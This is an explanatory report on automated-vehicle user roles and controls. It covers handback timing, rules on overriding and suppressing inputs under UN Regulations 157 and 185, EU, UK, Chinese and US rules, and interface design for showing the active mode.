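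Some of this work reached the amendments to existing rules that regulators prepared in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposal to set requirements for door-closure warnings and door locks in vehicles with an ADSF-2 feature, the type that needs no fallback user. A warning lamp on the dashboard is enough when a driver will see it, but if the driver's seat is empty, the warning has to reach a passenger, a remote operator or the system itself. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS amendments consistency check* proposes better wording on speedometers while an automated feature is active. A fallback user has little use for a speedometer while reading, but will want one when taking over.

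When no driver is present, EU law gives much of this work to the system. The European Commission's regulation requires the ADS to activate the vehicle's other systems when necessary, for example to open doors, run the wipers in rain or turn on the heating. If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on a remote operator, that person must be able to see the cabin through cameras and open powered doors remotely. The manufacturer must also write an operating manual with the checks, maintenance and instructions that the owner, the transport company and the occupants need.

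Fastening seat belts is harder to hand over to the car, because the system can detect an unfastened belt but cannot fasten it. It can only warn the passenger, keep the car from setting off or call a person for help. The same applies to a coat caught in a door. However well the car drives, people on board or staff who can reach it still have to do the tasks that need hands.

### The fogged windscreen

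Suppose the commuter with the traffic-jam feature is in a queue on a cold, dry morning. The air is recirculating to keep out exhaust fumes, and the windscreen has slowly misted over during the fifteen minutes the commuter has been reading. The mist does not slow the car, because its radar does not sense through the windscreen and its forward camera has its own small heated patch of glass. A designer who considered only what the system needs would wrongly conclude that nobody needs the demister.

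Then the queue clears and the car issues a takeover request. Under UN Regulation No. 157, the car normally waits at least ten seconds for a response before it begins stopping by itself. The EU's approval test for demisters allows ten minutes to clear 90 per cent of the glass directly in front of the driver. Most demisters clear a light mist faster than that, but ten seconds is too short for a heavy one, so the commuter could find the right button immediately and still be unable to see the road.

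How soon someone needs a control therefore depends partly on how long the control takes to work. If the glass needs three minutes to clear and the commuter has ten seconds to take over, the demister must already have been running for two minutes and fifty seconds when the request comes. The commuter needs both the demister and the brake for driving and not for reading, but only the brake can be left until the handback, because it acts almost at once.

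STPA's questions reveal other ways this can go wrong. The commuter might switch on the demister early enough but then turn down the fan to hear a phone call. Blowing air over a damp cooling unit can mist the glass further. Or the automatic climate control might keep the windscreen clear but leave the side windows fogged, which the commuter would discover when trying to change lanes.

The simplest remedy is for the car to keep the glass clear throughout automated driving, even if its sensors don't need it clear. Under Brouwer's rule about imperfect automation, the commuter should still have a manual demister within reach, since a humidity sensor can miss a fogged patch. The car could also check the glass before a planned handback and start demisting in time, but if it relied on this alone, the commuter could face fogged glass after a sudden request to take over, such as one caused by a sensor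 failure.

EU law does not quite cover this case. The duty to run wipers and heating applies to fully automated vehicles. Some of these, which the European Commission calls dual mode vehicles, also have a driver's seat, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill. Their driver can therefore wait for the glass to clear, unlike the commuter at motorway speed.

A newer rule is closer in wording. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the earlier regulation in March 2026 and added requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. When the parking feature switches off, the car must, where applicable, set its controls, indicators and warnings to a state appropriate for manual driving. A similar rule for a motorway feature would also need to require that the controls have taken effect by handback.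 If the windscreen is fogged and the demister comes on at full power only at handback, the demister is in an appropriate state but the driver still can't see.

### What the law leaves with the user

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, the user-in-charge keeps some duties unrelated to how the car drives. The Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies whose 2022 joint report led to the Act, gave the examples of carrying insurance, checking loads and making sure children wear their seat belts. The seat belt duty affects the dashboard. If a child in the back unbuckles while the car is driving, the user-in-charge needs to find out, even when watching a film.

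The law differs in other countries. *Automated Driving Roles* summarises South Korean law as requiring a driver who has to take over to respond promptly and operate "the steering, braking, and other controls". "Other controls" could easily include the wipers and the lights. French law relieves the driver of responsibility for manoeuvres that the system performs, except in emergencies or when the authorities give directions. A user in France may therefore need the driving controls to follow a police officer's directions.

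China's GB 44721:2026 is a technical standard for vehicles, so it binds manufacturers, and the user's duties depend on traffic law. According to *Automated Driving Roles*, the standard defines a driver as someone inside the vehicle, while an earlier Chinese terminology standard allows a driver to be outside it. A manufacturer that follows the newer definition therefore can't meet a requirement for the driver's controls by putting them in a remote control room. GlobalAutoRegs records that China's representative told a UN meeting in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

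Some US safety standards are still written for a person looking through the windscreen. NHTSA announced in September 2025 that it would propose changes for vehicles with an ADS and no manual controls. The announcement covered the standards on gear selection and its display (No. 102), windscreen defrosting and demisting (No. 103), wipers and washers (No. 104) and lamps (No. 108).

The case for dropping these requirements is strongest for the gear display, because a passenger who cannot choose a gear has no reason to know which one is engaged. The case is less simple for clear glass, because a passenger about to step out of a robotaxi needs to see whether a cyclist is coming, though the side windows matter more for that than the windscreen. NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. Its list of possible chapters, which GlobalAutoRegs reproduces, includes the human-machine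 interface, accessible design and driverless deployment. Comments are open until the end of July 2027.

### How passengers stop the car and call for help

EU law is more specific about passengers. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, a fully automated vehicle must give its occupants a way to request a "minimal risk manoeuvre", in which the ADS stops the vehicle in the safest possible place. Passengers must also have a way to get out once the vehicle has stopped. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe.

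When a passenger requests a stop, the ADS should aim to slow down at no more than 4 m/s², rather than brake as it would in an emergency, unless something has failed badly. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h needs about three and a half seconds and 24 metres to stop, but finding a safe place can take far longer, as it might have in the Phoenix car park. The passenger needs some sign that the car has accepted the request, or they will assume the button is broken.

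The vehicle must also let occupants call a remote operator by sound and video, through a control clearly marked with a sign such as the international symbol for an emergency telephone. Such a link could have helped the woman in San Francisco. But the rule requires it only if a remote operator is part of the manufacturer's safety concept, although passengers in other vehicles can fall ill or be harassed just as easily. The San Francisco case also shows why the doors should unlock only when it is safe, since unlocking them as soon as the car stopped could have let the two men in.

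The 2026 amendment leaves these passenger requirements unchanged and adds some for valet parking. If the feature's design allows people in the car while it parks, the manufacturer must take measures against foreseeable misuse by them. Otherwise, the feature may operate only when no person or animal is inside. The European Commission also requires the operating manual to define every role needed for safe operation and to allocate the tasks, so the assignment step is legally required for these cars.

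### The controls, role by role

The table applies the five steps to the three UN roles. The last column gives the legal basis where there is one, and the other cells rest on the task analysis. "Before handback" means the control must be working by the time the user starts to drive. If the control is slow to act, it must also have taken effect by then.

| Group and control | Driver | Fallback user | Passenger | Legal basis |
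|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion: steering wheel, pedals, gear selector | Now | Before handback | Not needed | Fallback user: UN rules require contact with the steering control before the ADS finishes deactivating |
| Automation: button to start automated driving | Now | Not needed | Not needed | |
| Automation: control to end automated driving | Not needed | Now | Not needed | |
| Visibility: wipers, demister | Now | Before handback | Not needed | Passenger: the ADS must run wipers and heating (European Commission) |
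| Signalling: indicators, horn | Now | Before handback | Not needed | Passenger: the ADS must signal and use the horn (European Commission) |
| Protection: seat belts | Now | Now | Now | Fallback user: British user-in-charge keeps the duty to see that children wear them |
| Protection: adjustment of the driver's seat | Now | Not needed | Not needed | Fallback user: UN rules require a correct seating position |
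| Protection: door release, when stopped | Now | Now | Now | Passenger: a way out at standstill (European Commission) |
| Help or stop: request for a safe stop | Not needed | Now | Now | Passenger: required (European Commission) |
| Help or stop: call for help | Now | Now | Now | Passenger: required if the safety concept includes a remote operator (European Commission) |

Some of the cells are debatable. A fallback user can stop the car by taking over and braking, but still needs a separate stop request because someone who feels faint should not have to start driving in order to stop. The fallback user's seat adjustment is marked "not needed" because the seat should already be in position. BMW's Personal Pilot also blocks this adjustment.

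The motion controls may need a stricter rule. A person with one hand on the wheel and both feet tucked up on the seat meets the current requirement for contact with the steering wheel but cannot brake. In October 2026 Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed requiring instead that the user be in a physical position to operate the driving controls, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

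The passenger column fits a robotaxi better than a private car with a steering wheel. The person in ISO's motorway example will have to drive at the exit, so the fallback user's column better shows which driving controls they need beforehand. The table also assumes that a passenger can see, hear and reach the controls for help. A blind passenger travelling alone may be unable to use a stop request that appears only as a touchscreen icon.

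### Three roles or fifteen?

Three columns may be too few. Brouwer counts 15 possible roles for a user in a given driving environment, based on discussions with other human factors specialists who advise the UN regulators. The list of names has 18 entries, including a remote driver, a remote user and a "safety steward".

The number 15 may come from combining five states across two kinds of work. A person may be in any of these states: performing a task alone, performing it with assistance, supervising the automation, being available if needed, or being unavailable, perhaps asleep. The state can differ between operational work, such as keeping in lane, and tactical work, such as deciding when to overtake. If the automation never does more of the tactical work than of the operational work, there are 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 combinations. The role names range from "conventional driver", who performs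 everything, to "ADS user", who need not be available for anything.

The combinations in between are harder to classify. On this reading, a "fallback driver" decides when to change lanes while the car steers, and has to steer only if the car prompts them. They need the indicator lever now and the steering wheel before the car hands back the steering. Under the UN definition they are a driver, because they perform part of the dynamic driving task, so the table would assign them every driving control at once. A designer who used only the three UN roles could miss that this person has no reason to hold the wheel and may have let go of it.

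Fifteen roles may be too many for drivers to learn, since people have struggled with far fewer. Some drivers in Gothenburg lost track of three modes, and TNO's testers had trouble with some of the BMW's eight. A driver might meet only a few of the 15 roles in one car, but would meet others in a hired car or after buying a new one. Brouwer cautions that some of the roles may never exist, and that people may not be able to fill all the others safely. The number of roles also doesn't show how demanding each one is.

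The framework that UN regulators adopted has only three user roles, although the GlobalAutoRegs catalogue lists a proposal to define more among the expert group's papers for April 2025. Having fewer roles makes the system easier to teach and leaves less to explain on the dashboard.

The longer list is still useful to the engineers, who can work through it without showing it to customers. If two of the 15 roles need the same controls at the same moments, the car can present them as one. If they need different controls, a shared name hides the difference, and the manufacturer may do better to drop the feature that creates the extra role.

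## What should happen when a user operates a control while the system is driving?

A fallback user needs the steering wheel and pedals within reach, so someone will eventually turn or press one while the system is driving. They may do it on purpose, because they have seen a motorcycle that the car seems to have missed, or by accident, when a laptop slips off their knees and hits the wheel. The car may measure much the same thing in both cases, a force on a control for a fraction of a second. Its designer has to decide in advance how it should respond.

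### Six possible responses

Suppose the commuter is in the traffic jam with the automated feature on and presses the brake. The car could respond in six ways.

| Response | What the car does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the input and hand over | Brakes and ends automated driving | Someone who kicked the pedal by accident suddenly has to drive |
| Act on the input and keep driving | Brakes, while the system goes on steering | The commuter may think they have taken over completely |
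| Blend | Combines the commuter's input with the system's, and reduces the system's share as the commuter takes over | The commuter can't easily tell how much the system is still doing |
| Ask for confirmation | Waits for a second sign, such as a grip on the wheel | The extra step costs time in an emergency |
| Delay | Completes an emergency manoeuvre first | The commuter may think the pedal is broken |
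| Ignore | Carries on as before | A justified press has no effect |

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) defines an override as an input that takes precedence over the system's command while the system is still active. If the commuter brakes hard with both hands in their lap, the car slows but the system keeps steering. Deactivation means automated driving ends, as when the commuter brakes hard while holding the wheel. Suppression means the car deliberately ignores or weakens an input. If the commuter pulls the wheel towards a lane where a lorry is alongside, the car may hold its course.

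An override can therefore leave the commuter controlling the speed while their foot is on the brake, with the system still steering. Under the newer UN definitions, this arguably makes them a driver, although they have not taken hold of the wheel and may not realise it.

### What Regulation No. 157 requires

Regulation No. 157 applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that have a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. It deals with each control separately.

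| Input | Effect while the system is driving | Does it end automated driving? |
|---|---|---|
| Steering wheel | Overrides the steering if the force and duration exceed a threshold | Yes, if the user is holding the wheel and the car has not suppressed the input |
| Brake | Overrides the system if the user brakes harder than it does, or holds the car at a standstill; a press above a threshold also triggers a takeover request | Yes, if the press overrides the system and the user is holding the wheel |
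| Accelerator | May override the system's control of speed; a press above a threshold also triggers a takeover request | Yes, if the press overrides the system and the user is holding the wheel |
| Indicator | Triggers a takeover request | Not by itself |
| Off switch | None until the user operates it deliberately | Yes, if the user has control of the steering |
| Seat belt | Unfastening it triggers a takeover request | Not by itself |

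Almost every way of ending automated driving requires the user to be holding the wheel, because otherwise nobody would be steering when the system stopped. This includes the off switch. The manufacturer can either put the switch on the steering wheel or have the car check that the user is holding the wheel before it responds. If a user presses a switch on the centre console without holding the wheel, the system should keep driving.

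The off switch also needs protection against accidental use. The regulation's examples are a press longer than a set time, a double press, and two separate inputs at once. These precautions make the switch slower to use than the brake, which is acceptable if the commuter only wants to leave at the next exit, but in an emergency the wheel and brake are the better choice. The same switch must turn the system on and off, and it must stay visible while the system is driving.

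The threshold for steering must depend on whether the user is attentive. The car can check whether they are looking at the road ahead or in the mirrors, or whether their head is turned towards the driving task. A firm pull from someone watching the road is more likely to be deliberate than the same pull from someone asleep. The regulation does not specify a force or duration, so manufacturers choose their own and justify them to the organisation that tests the car. A pull that works in one make may therefore do nothing in another.

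The wording of the pedal rules also helps explain the BMW incident, in which the driver floored the accelerator and nothing happened. Harder braking "shall" override the system, but pressing the accelerator only "may" do so. BMW was therefore allowed, but not required, to let the pedal speed the car up while the system went on steering, provided the car still met the other requirements, such as keeping a safe distance.

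The user's power to intervene has three exceptions. The car may weaken or ignore an input if it detects that the input would create an imminent risk of collision, meaning a collision it could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². During an emergency manoeuvre, it may delay deactivating the system until the danger has passed. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the system, the manufacturer may use different rules, which it must declare and the testers assess. The regulation's introduction says the driver can override the system "at any time", but the detailed provisions are narrower.

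Once the system is off, the car may not switch by itself to a function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Steering support may still fade out gradually to help the driver get used to the wheel again, and emergency braking stays on. The ban on automatic switching explains why the BMW switches to manual driving after Personal Pilot. In a car approved under Regulation No. 157, the commuter would therefore have to turn on assisted driving separately, which makes the change from automated driving harder to miss.

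### What Regulation No. 185 requires of the user

UN Regulation No. 185, which covers much more than lane keeping, sets out a deactivation procedure for passing driving from the system to a person. Either the system or the user can start it. According to AUTOCRYPT, a system with an ADSF-1 feature must verify that the fallback user is ready before it transfers control.

Under the regulation, a user who is fit to take over is "suitably engaged". The user has to touch the steering control and look at the area relevant to the driving task. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a set of late corrections to the draft, settled on "the" relevant area, in the singular. Read literally, this is stricter than Regulation No. 157, which also accepts a look in the mirrors. But a commuter who checks a mirror before moving out may be better prepared than one who stares straight ahead.

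Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want to change this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, their autumn 2026 proposals would let users look at several relevant areas, but would also require them to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control. A small correction to keep the car in its lane is better evidence that the user is driving than a hand on the wheel, which shows only that somebody is there.

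The same group argues that someone could misread the current text as requiring the system to start the deactivation procedure whenever the user asks to take over. That would be dangerous with an ADSF-2 feature, which needs no fallback user. For example, a drunk owner travelling home in the driver's seat might press the off switch. Under the proposal, an ADSF-2 feature could start the procedure only if it can assess the user as available to become the driver. The system would still have to respond to the request, but it could refuse.

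This solves only part of the problem, because a camera that checks for open eyes and an upright head may not detect that someone is drunk. A manufacturer worried about drunk passengers may prefer to disable the driving controls altogether.

### Suppressing controls and disabling the brake

The framework allows manual controls to keep working while the ADS is active. It requires safeguards against foreseeable misuse, and Inside Global Tech gives disabling those controls as an example, not as a requirement for every car. Disabling them would be a strange choice for a car whose fallback user might need to brake.

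The UN expert group's consolidated draft of 23 May 2025, catalogued as UNECE's *ADS* (2025), drew two proposals on controls. One sought to amend the provision on suppressing controls, so the draft must already have contained one. The other, China's *ADS* (2025), dated 24 June, dealt with the state of vehicle controls. The catalogue does not record a decision on either. Suppression was still under consideration a year later, since Inside Global Tech was then describing disabled controls as a safeguard.

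While the system drives, even a working control may be in a position that doesn't match what the car is doing. The indicator lever may be in neutral while the indicators are flashing, or the gear selector may still point to a gear that the system has since changed. The mismatch remains if the user takes over at that moment. A designer can move the physical control to match the function, reset the function to match the control, or use controls that spring back to the centre, so that their position doesn't indicate a setting.

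Brakes have needed special attention because the ordinary braking rules are written for a driver with a working pedal. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a proposed amendment that would let manufacturers disable the braking controls while an automated feature is active, though the car would still have to pass braking tests in manual mode. Before the feature starts, the braking system would also have to report any warnings and detected faults to the automated driving system. The automated system needs these electronic messages because it can't feel a soft pedal as a driver can.

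This was part of a wider effort to fit the existing rules to automated vehicles. UNECE's *FADS task force status report to GRVA* (2025) describes amendments to the braking rules that relax the requirements for manual controls in two vehicle categories, X and Y. An amendment to the steering rules sets baseline requirements for manual controls in those categories and covers remote control. In June 2025 the UN working party kept these amendments on its agenda for September.

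Permission to disable the brake does not remove other requirements. Under Regulation No. 157, a user who brakes harder than the system must be able to override it, so a lane-keeping system approved under that regulation could not permanently disable the brake pedal. The permission is more useful for an ADSF-2 car that has a driver's seat but does not need an occupant who can drive.

### Comparing the expected harms

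A live control can cause harm when someone operates it by accident, and a suppressed control can cause harm when someone has a good reason to intervene. Designers can compare the two by estimating four quantities for a given control over, say, a million hours of automated driving:

- *A*, the number of accidental or mistaken inputs
- *H*, the average harm when the car acts on one of them
- *J*, the number of justified interventions
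- *B*, the average harm when the car blocks one of them

The expected harm is then *A* × *H* if the control stays live and *J* × *B* if it is suppressed. If these are the only two options, the control should stay live when *A* × *H* is smaller. *A* includes mistaken inputs that are deliberate, such as when someone looks up from a book, sees brake lights and swerves although the car was already slowing down.

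A third option is to filter inputs, for example by responding to the pedal only if the user is also gripping the wheel. This blocks most accidental inputs but also some justified ones. The numbers below are invented to show how to compare the options for a brake pedal, and the unit of harm is arbitrary.

| Person in the driver's seat | Live pedal | Suppressed pedal | Filtered pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
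| Fallback user | 200 × 0.1 = 20 | 50 × 2 = 100 | (5 × 2) + (10 × 0.1) = 11 |
| Passenger | 600 × 0.1 = 60 | 5 × 2 = 10 | (3 × 2) + (30 × 0.1) = 9 |

In this example, the fallback user makes 200 accidental presses and 50 justified ones. Leaving the pedal active does much less harm than disabling it. The filter does even less harm, assuming it stops 95 per cent of the accidental presses and only 10 per cent of the justified ones.

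The passenger makes three times as many accidental presses, because they may be asleep or have a child on their lap. They make only a tenth as many justified presses, because they have no reason to watch the road. A dead pedal is now better than a live one. The filter is hardly better than the dead pedal, because the example assumes that three of the five passengers with a good reason to brake don't know they have to grip the wheel.

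These results are sensitive to the estimates. If blocking a justified press did twice as much harm, the fallback user's filter would score 21 and the live pedal would still score 20, so the filter would no longer be worthwhile. The accelerator needs separate estimates, since an accidental press could push the car into the one in front. That risk may justify a stricter filter than the brake has, but a stricter filter could also block a driver in the BMW's position, who had a reason to accelerate.

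Real estimates will be hard to get. Regulation No. 157 requires a data recorder that lets investigators reconstruct the interactions between system and driver, but a record of a pedal press does not show why somebody pressed it. Crash counts also leave out accidents that users prevented by braking.

A more basic problem with letting the system decide which inputs are dangerous is that its judgement is least reliable when it has misread the road, which is also when users have the best reason to intervene. Suppose a driver steers around a fallen ladder, towards a lane with a car some way behind. If the sensors detect the car but miss the ladder, the system may classify the steering as a collision risk and resist it. Using separate sensors to check the user's inputs would make this error less likely, though fog or low sun could still affect both sets.

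Authorities differ on whether users should always be able to override the system. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, contrasts two frameworks. According to the 2021 edition of SAE's taxonomy, the designer of a Level 4 or 5 system need not let a user take over the fallback, and may prevent it "in order to reduce crash risk". SAE does not specify when that would be justified. Under the framework of Germany's federal road research institute, users can always override functions that drive continuously.

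The German position is closer to the traditional one. *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* (Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid, 2020) traces the assumption that a driver is always in control to the Vienna Convention, the road traffic treaty that requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. The treaty was later amended to accommodate automated driving. But a fallback user who has been reading can press the pedals without knowing what is happening on the road, so the number of mistaken inputs matters as much as the number of accidental ones.

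For passengers, a designer can avoid much of the conflict by giving the input a different meaning. Pressing the brake in an ADSF-2 car could request a safe stop. The car would look for a suitable place and pull over, so an accidental press would only delay the trip by a few minutes. A passenger who sees a child run into the road would get too little braking too late, but few passengers will be watching closely enough to notice the child before the sensors detect the child.

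### When the user and the car are in different modes

Whatever response the designer chooses, the user may misjudge whether the system is still driving. They may think it is still on when it has stopped, which leaves nobody driving, or they may think they have taken over when it is still on, and then steer against it. A change of mode can also fail partway through, so that the user has started to take over but the system is still controlling the car.

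In *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017) developed a way to derive safety requirements for the interface from such cases. They deal with three risks: unfair transition, mode confusion and stuck in transition. A transition would be unfair if, for example, the system gave the driving to someone who had not agreed to take it. The analyst first assumes how many mistakes the driver might make (one, two or several), then works out which parts of the interface must function correctly to keep those mistakes from leading to any of the three. Those parts receive safety requirements, so the manufacturer must develop them to a stricter standard.

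In their worked example, a Level 4 system, requirements on a control's sensor and lock were enough, and the displays needed none. This could work with a lever that has one position for manual driving and one for automated driving. A lock holds the lever until the system is ready for the change, and a sensor registers when the driver has moved it. A driver who misreads the screen and pulls too early cannot shift the lever, so the mistake has no effect. The lock has to be very reliable, because if it fails to open, the driver cannot change modes, and if it opens too soon, the change may happen before the system is ready.

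This result concerns only which components must not fail. A clear display can still save the driver a lot of pulling on a locked lever. The result also comes from an analysis of a design, so it does not show how real drivers would use the lever. A Level 4 system can keep driving or stop safely while the lever stays locked, but a Level 3 system is less able to wait because it may have reached its limits and need the person to take over.

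Monkhouse and colleagues address the problem earlier, when engineers are still looking for hazards. Their model divides driving into strategy, such as choosing a route; manoeuvring, such as negotiating a junction; and control, such as turning the wheel. It also represents how the human and the machine each perceive the road and update their expectations. They applied the model to three driver assistance systems and found it promising for identifying hazards that arise because human and machine share the driving, though analysts would still need a method for using it.

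The three levels help to interpret an input. A commuter who pushes the indicator lever is asking for a manoeuvre, perhaps because they want to take the next exit. Under Regulation No. 157, the car responds with a takeover request, which offers them the whole driving task even if they only wanted the car to change lanes. If they ignore the request, the car will eventually start to stop.

Under the same regulation, a user can take hold of the wheel while the system keeps driving. Suppose the car issues a takeover request and the commuter grips the wheel while still looking at a phone on the passenger seat. A grip alone ends automated driving only if the system confirms that the user is attentive, so the system keeps driving. The commuter may believe that they are in control. Ten seconds after the request began, the car may start braking to a stop. Turning the wheel firmly or pressing the brake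 would have ended automated driving, but the commuter had no reason to try either.

The autumn 2026 proposals for Regulation No. 185 would require the system to end the deactivation procedure and bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if the user is not suitably engaged when the available time runs out. If the user had started the procedure, the system could return to normal automated driving instead. In either case, the car would have to tell the user promptly that the procedure had ended, and why.

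The proposals would also replace an abrupt switch with blending, in which the system gradually reduces its steering and braking as the user takes control. It could increase them again if the car began to respond unsafely. This could help a commuter who turns the wheel too sharply in the first second after looking up. But it could also cause new confusion, because the commuter would feel the wheel move against them just when they thought they had taken over. The more smoothly the system intervenes, the harder it may be for the commuter to notice.

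### Users who intervene during an automatic stop

The conflict is sharpest when the car is already stopping itself. Under Regulation No. 157, a car whose user has not responded to a takeover request must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s², apart from short jolts to get the user's attention. At that rate, the car takes about four seconds and 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, and about nine seconds and 163 metres from 130 km/h. The user may wake up or look up at any point during the stop.

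The car must stop wherever reduces the risk most, but it can use the hard shoulder only if it can change lanes by itself. Otherwise it stops in its own lane. A commuter who looks up to find the car braking in the middle lane, with an empty hard shoulder two lanes away, may be alarmed and has an obvious motive to grab the wheel.

Karakaya carried out four studies of this situation. In the first, a video survey, people judged various automatic stops so that Karakaya could compare their intentions with what automated vehicles do. The second examined whether allowing or blocking drivers' interventions reduced the risk of a collision. For the third, Karakaya developed a head-up display, which places information over the driver's view of the road, to help drivers decide what to do. The fourth examined whether drivers around the automated car could cope with the stop.

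Across the studies, drivers preferred different manoeuvres from the ones automated vehicles perform. Karakaya found that this mismatch was the main reason drivers intervened and handled the situation themselves. Many drivers who intervene during a stop are therefore acting on a different plan, which may look better from the driver's seat. A designer would be wrong to treat every such intervention as panic or an accident.

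A driver's preferred plan can still be dangerous. The commuter heading for the hard shoulder has to cross another lane and may not have looked in the mirror since switching the feature on. Karakaya concludes that targeted measures, such as supporting the driver's decision according to the traffic in neighbouring lanes, can reduce the collision risk in some circumstances. There is little reason to stop the commuter from steering into an empty lane, but the car could discourage or block the move if the lane is occupied.

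Another remedy is to make the car's plan more like the driver's. If the car can reach the hard shoulder by itself, the commuter has less reason to intervene, and the question of whether to block them comes up less often. The sensors and testing would cost more than a message on a screen. Unlike a rule about overrides, this remedy would also help a user who never wakes up.

Under Regulation No. 157, the user can still end automated driving during the stop by steering, or by using the pedals while holding the wheel. Holding the wheel without steering or braking ends it only if the user is attentive. A user who wakes suddenly and grabs the wheel therefore does not automatically become the driver, but a hard enough pull still overrides the steering unless the car detects that it would cause a collision.

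Once the car has stopped, the system switches off and the hazard lights stay on until someone turns them off. The car must not move away without manual input. The user can drive away manually but must restart the vehicle before switching the feature on again. A British paper from September 2026, listed for Regulation No. 185 on GlobalAutoRegs, treats the deactivation of a feature after such a stop and the duties that follow as open questions.

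## How can the interface show the right control at the right moment?

Contextual presentation means using facts about the current situation to decide which control to show, highlight or explain. For example, the BMW driver near Düsseldorf who floored the accelerator did not know that he had to hold the wheel more firmly. To prompt him in time, the car would have had to combine three facts: Personal Pilot was still active, so he was still the fallback user; he was pressing the accelerator; and the pedal would not work until the car registered his grip.

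### From the active mode to the lit control

The car first has to establish which mode is active. The display should get this from the computer commanding the steering and brakes, because a button press shows only what the user wanted. A proposal listed by UNECE for the guidance on Regulation No. 185 would define "off" as meaning that the automated driving system (ADS) can do nothing, while "on" would cover both driving and standby. Another listed proposal would add an "available" state within standby, in which no feature is driving but the ADS may be checking whether the car is inside its operational design domain. A start button should light up only when pressing it would work. In Gothenburg, drivers tried 19 times to start Level 3 where it was not available.

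Handing control back to the user can take ten seconds or more, and the user needs different controls during that time than before or after. The interface should therefore treat the handback as a separate mode, whereas the proposed diagram shows activation and deactivation as arrows between the states.

The user's role depends on the driving mode. The user is a driver in manual or assisted driving, a fallback user while an ADSF-1 feature is active, and a passenger while an ADSF-2 feature is active. During an override, when the user and the system share the driving, the display should show which of them is steering and which is controlling the speed.

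The role gives the car a list of controls the user may need, and the situation determines which of them to show now. A control has to appear early enough for the user to notice it, operate it and wait for it to work:

lead time = time to notice + time to operate + time to take effect + safety margin

Suppose the commuter needs 20 seconds to notice a prompt while reading and 5 seconds to press the demister, which takes 180 seconds to clear the glass. With a margin of 5 seconds, the car should show the demister 210 seconds before the handback. The steering wheel acts at once, so its lead time might be only ten seconds. The car can rarely predict the end of a traffic jam three and a half minutes ahead. When it can't, it should run the demister itself.

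Several controls may need attention at the same moment. *Human Factors Guidelines report 4* (Souman, van Weperen and colleagues, 2021), which TNO and the University of Groningen wrote for the Dutch road authority, puts safety-related information first, particularly if the driver has to act on it. In its example, a message that lane keeping is switching off takes priority over a navigation instruction. By the same rule, once a takeover request has begun, the prompt to hold the wheel should replace any prompt about the demister. Pressing the demister then would take up the commuter's attention without clearing the glass in time.

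Finally, the car has to check that the display matches the car's actual state. It can compare the mode on the screen with the mode the driving computer reports, and check that the screen or lamp is working. For example, a display controller can calculate a check value from a symbol's pixels and compare it with the expected value. A lamp check might have caught the green lights that stayed dark on the steering wheel of TNO's test car. None of these checks shows whether the user has seen or understood the symbol.

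### When the car cannot confirm who is driving

The display may lose contact with the driving computer, or two sensors may disagree about whether the user has taken the wheel. If the screen then shows that the system is driving when it is not, nobody may be steering. The opposite error is less dangerous because it leads the user to watch the road unnecessarily. The display should therefore show automated driving only while it keeps receiving confirmation that the system is driving, and should not leave the last known mode on the screen when confirmation stops.

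Drivers may not notice when a symbol disappears, as happened with the blue symbol and the 51-year-old Tesla driver in Wilson's study. A better response is a sound with an instruction that is safe whichever mode is active, such as "Hold the wheel and watch the road". Following it is necessary if the system isn't driving, and only slightly less comfortable for the user if it is. Meanwhile, the car should remove the start button and avoid marking the brake or steering wheel as inactive.

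This instruction is useless to a passenger who can't drive. For that person, the car should highlight the control for calling help, and it should not show that it is stopping until it has confirmed that it is.

Another idea is a "health bar" that shows the car's own estimate of its technical reliability. Carsten and Martens (2018) discuss this in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* and doubt that a failing system's diagnosis of itself would be useful. They note that assistance systems often show that they have detected the lane markings and still drive out of the lane. Even if the bar were accurate, a user who saw 70 per cent would still have to work out whether to put their hands on the wheel.

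### What the UN rules require the car to show

Under the draft of Global Technical Regulation No. 26, whose requirements match those of No. 185, the ADS must give "immediate feedback to indicate success or failure" when a user tries to activate a feature (quoted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2026 article by the law firm Sidley). Until the car confirms success, the person is still the driver, and the display should keep showing this.

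The provision would not help the driver in TNO's hypothetical case, who pressed the button next to the right one and then let go of the wheel. The system would have had no failure to report because it never received a request to start. That driver needed a display that always showed whether the car was driving itself.

In spring 2026, the European Transport Safety Council, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom submitted a proposal for the guidance on paragraph 6.2.2.1.4 of the UN Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal defines "while" in that paragraph as continuously presenting enough information for a user to take over the driving. Its examples are ambient lighting, tell-tales (small indicator lamps or symbols) and a change in the colour of the dashboard. The car would show information about adapted performance only when it applied.

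GlobalAutoRegs records that the UN working party submitted its guidance document, which has a part on interactions between the ADS and users, to the World Forum in November 2026. UNECE describes the draft as support for applying the rules, without new obligations, so a manufacturer could still argue that some other continuous display gives the user enough information.

Ambient light can show a mode very well, but light alone seems unlikely to be enough for a takeover. A blue glow along the dashboard may remind the commuter that the car is driving. It does not show that the accelerator works only with a grip on the wheel, or that the windscreen needs demisting. The interface therefore needs both the continuous display and prompts that appear when a particular control matters.

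The guidance also affects where those prompts should go. A fallback user has to look at "the driving task relevant area" before taking over. The expert group accepted a proposal with accompanying guidance that divides this area into zones, including the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. On this reading, a look in the mirror can count, even though "area" is singular. A prompt on the instrument display draws the user's eyes to a relevant zone, while one on a central touchscreen may draw them away from all of the listed zones.

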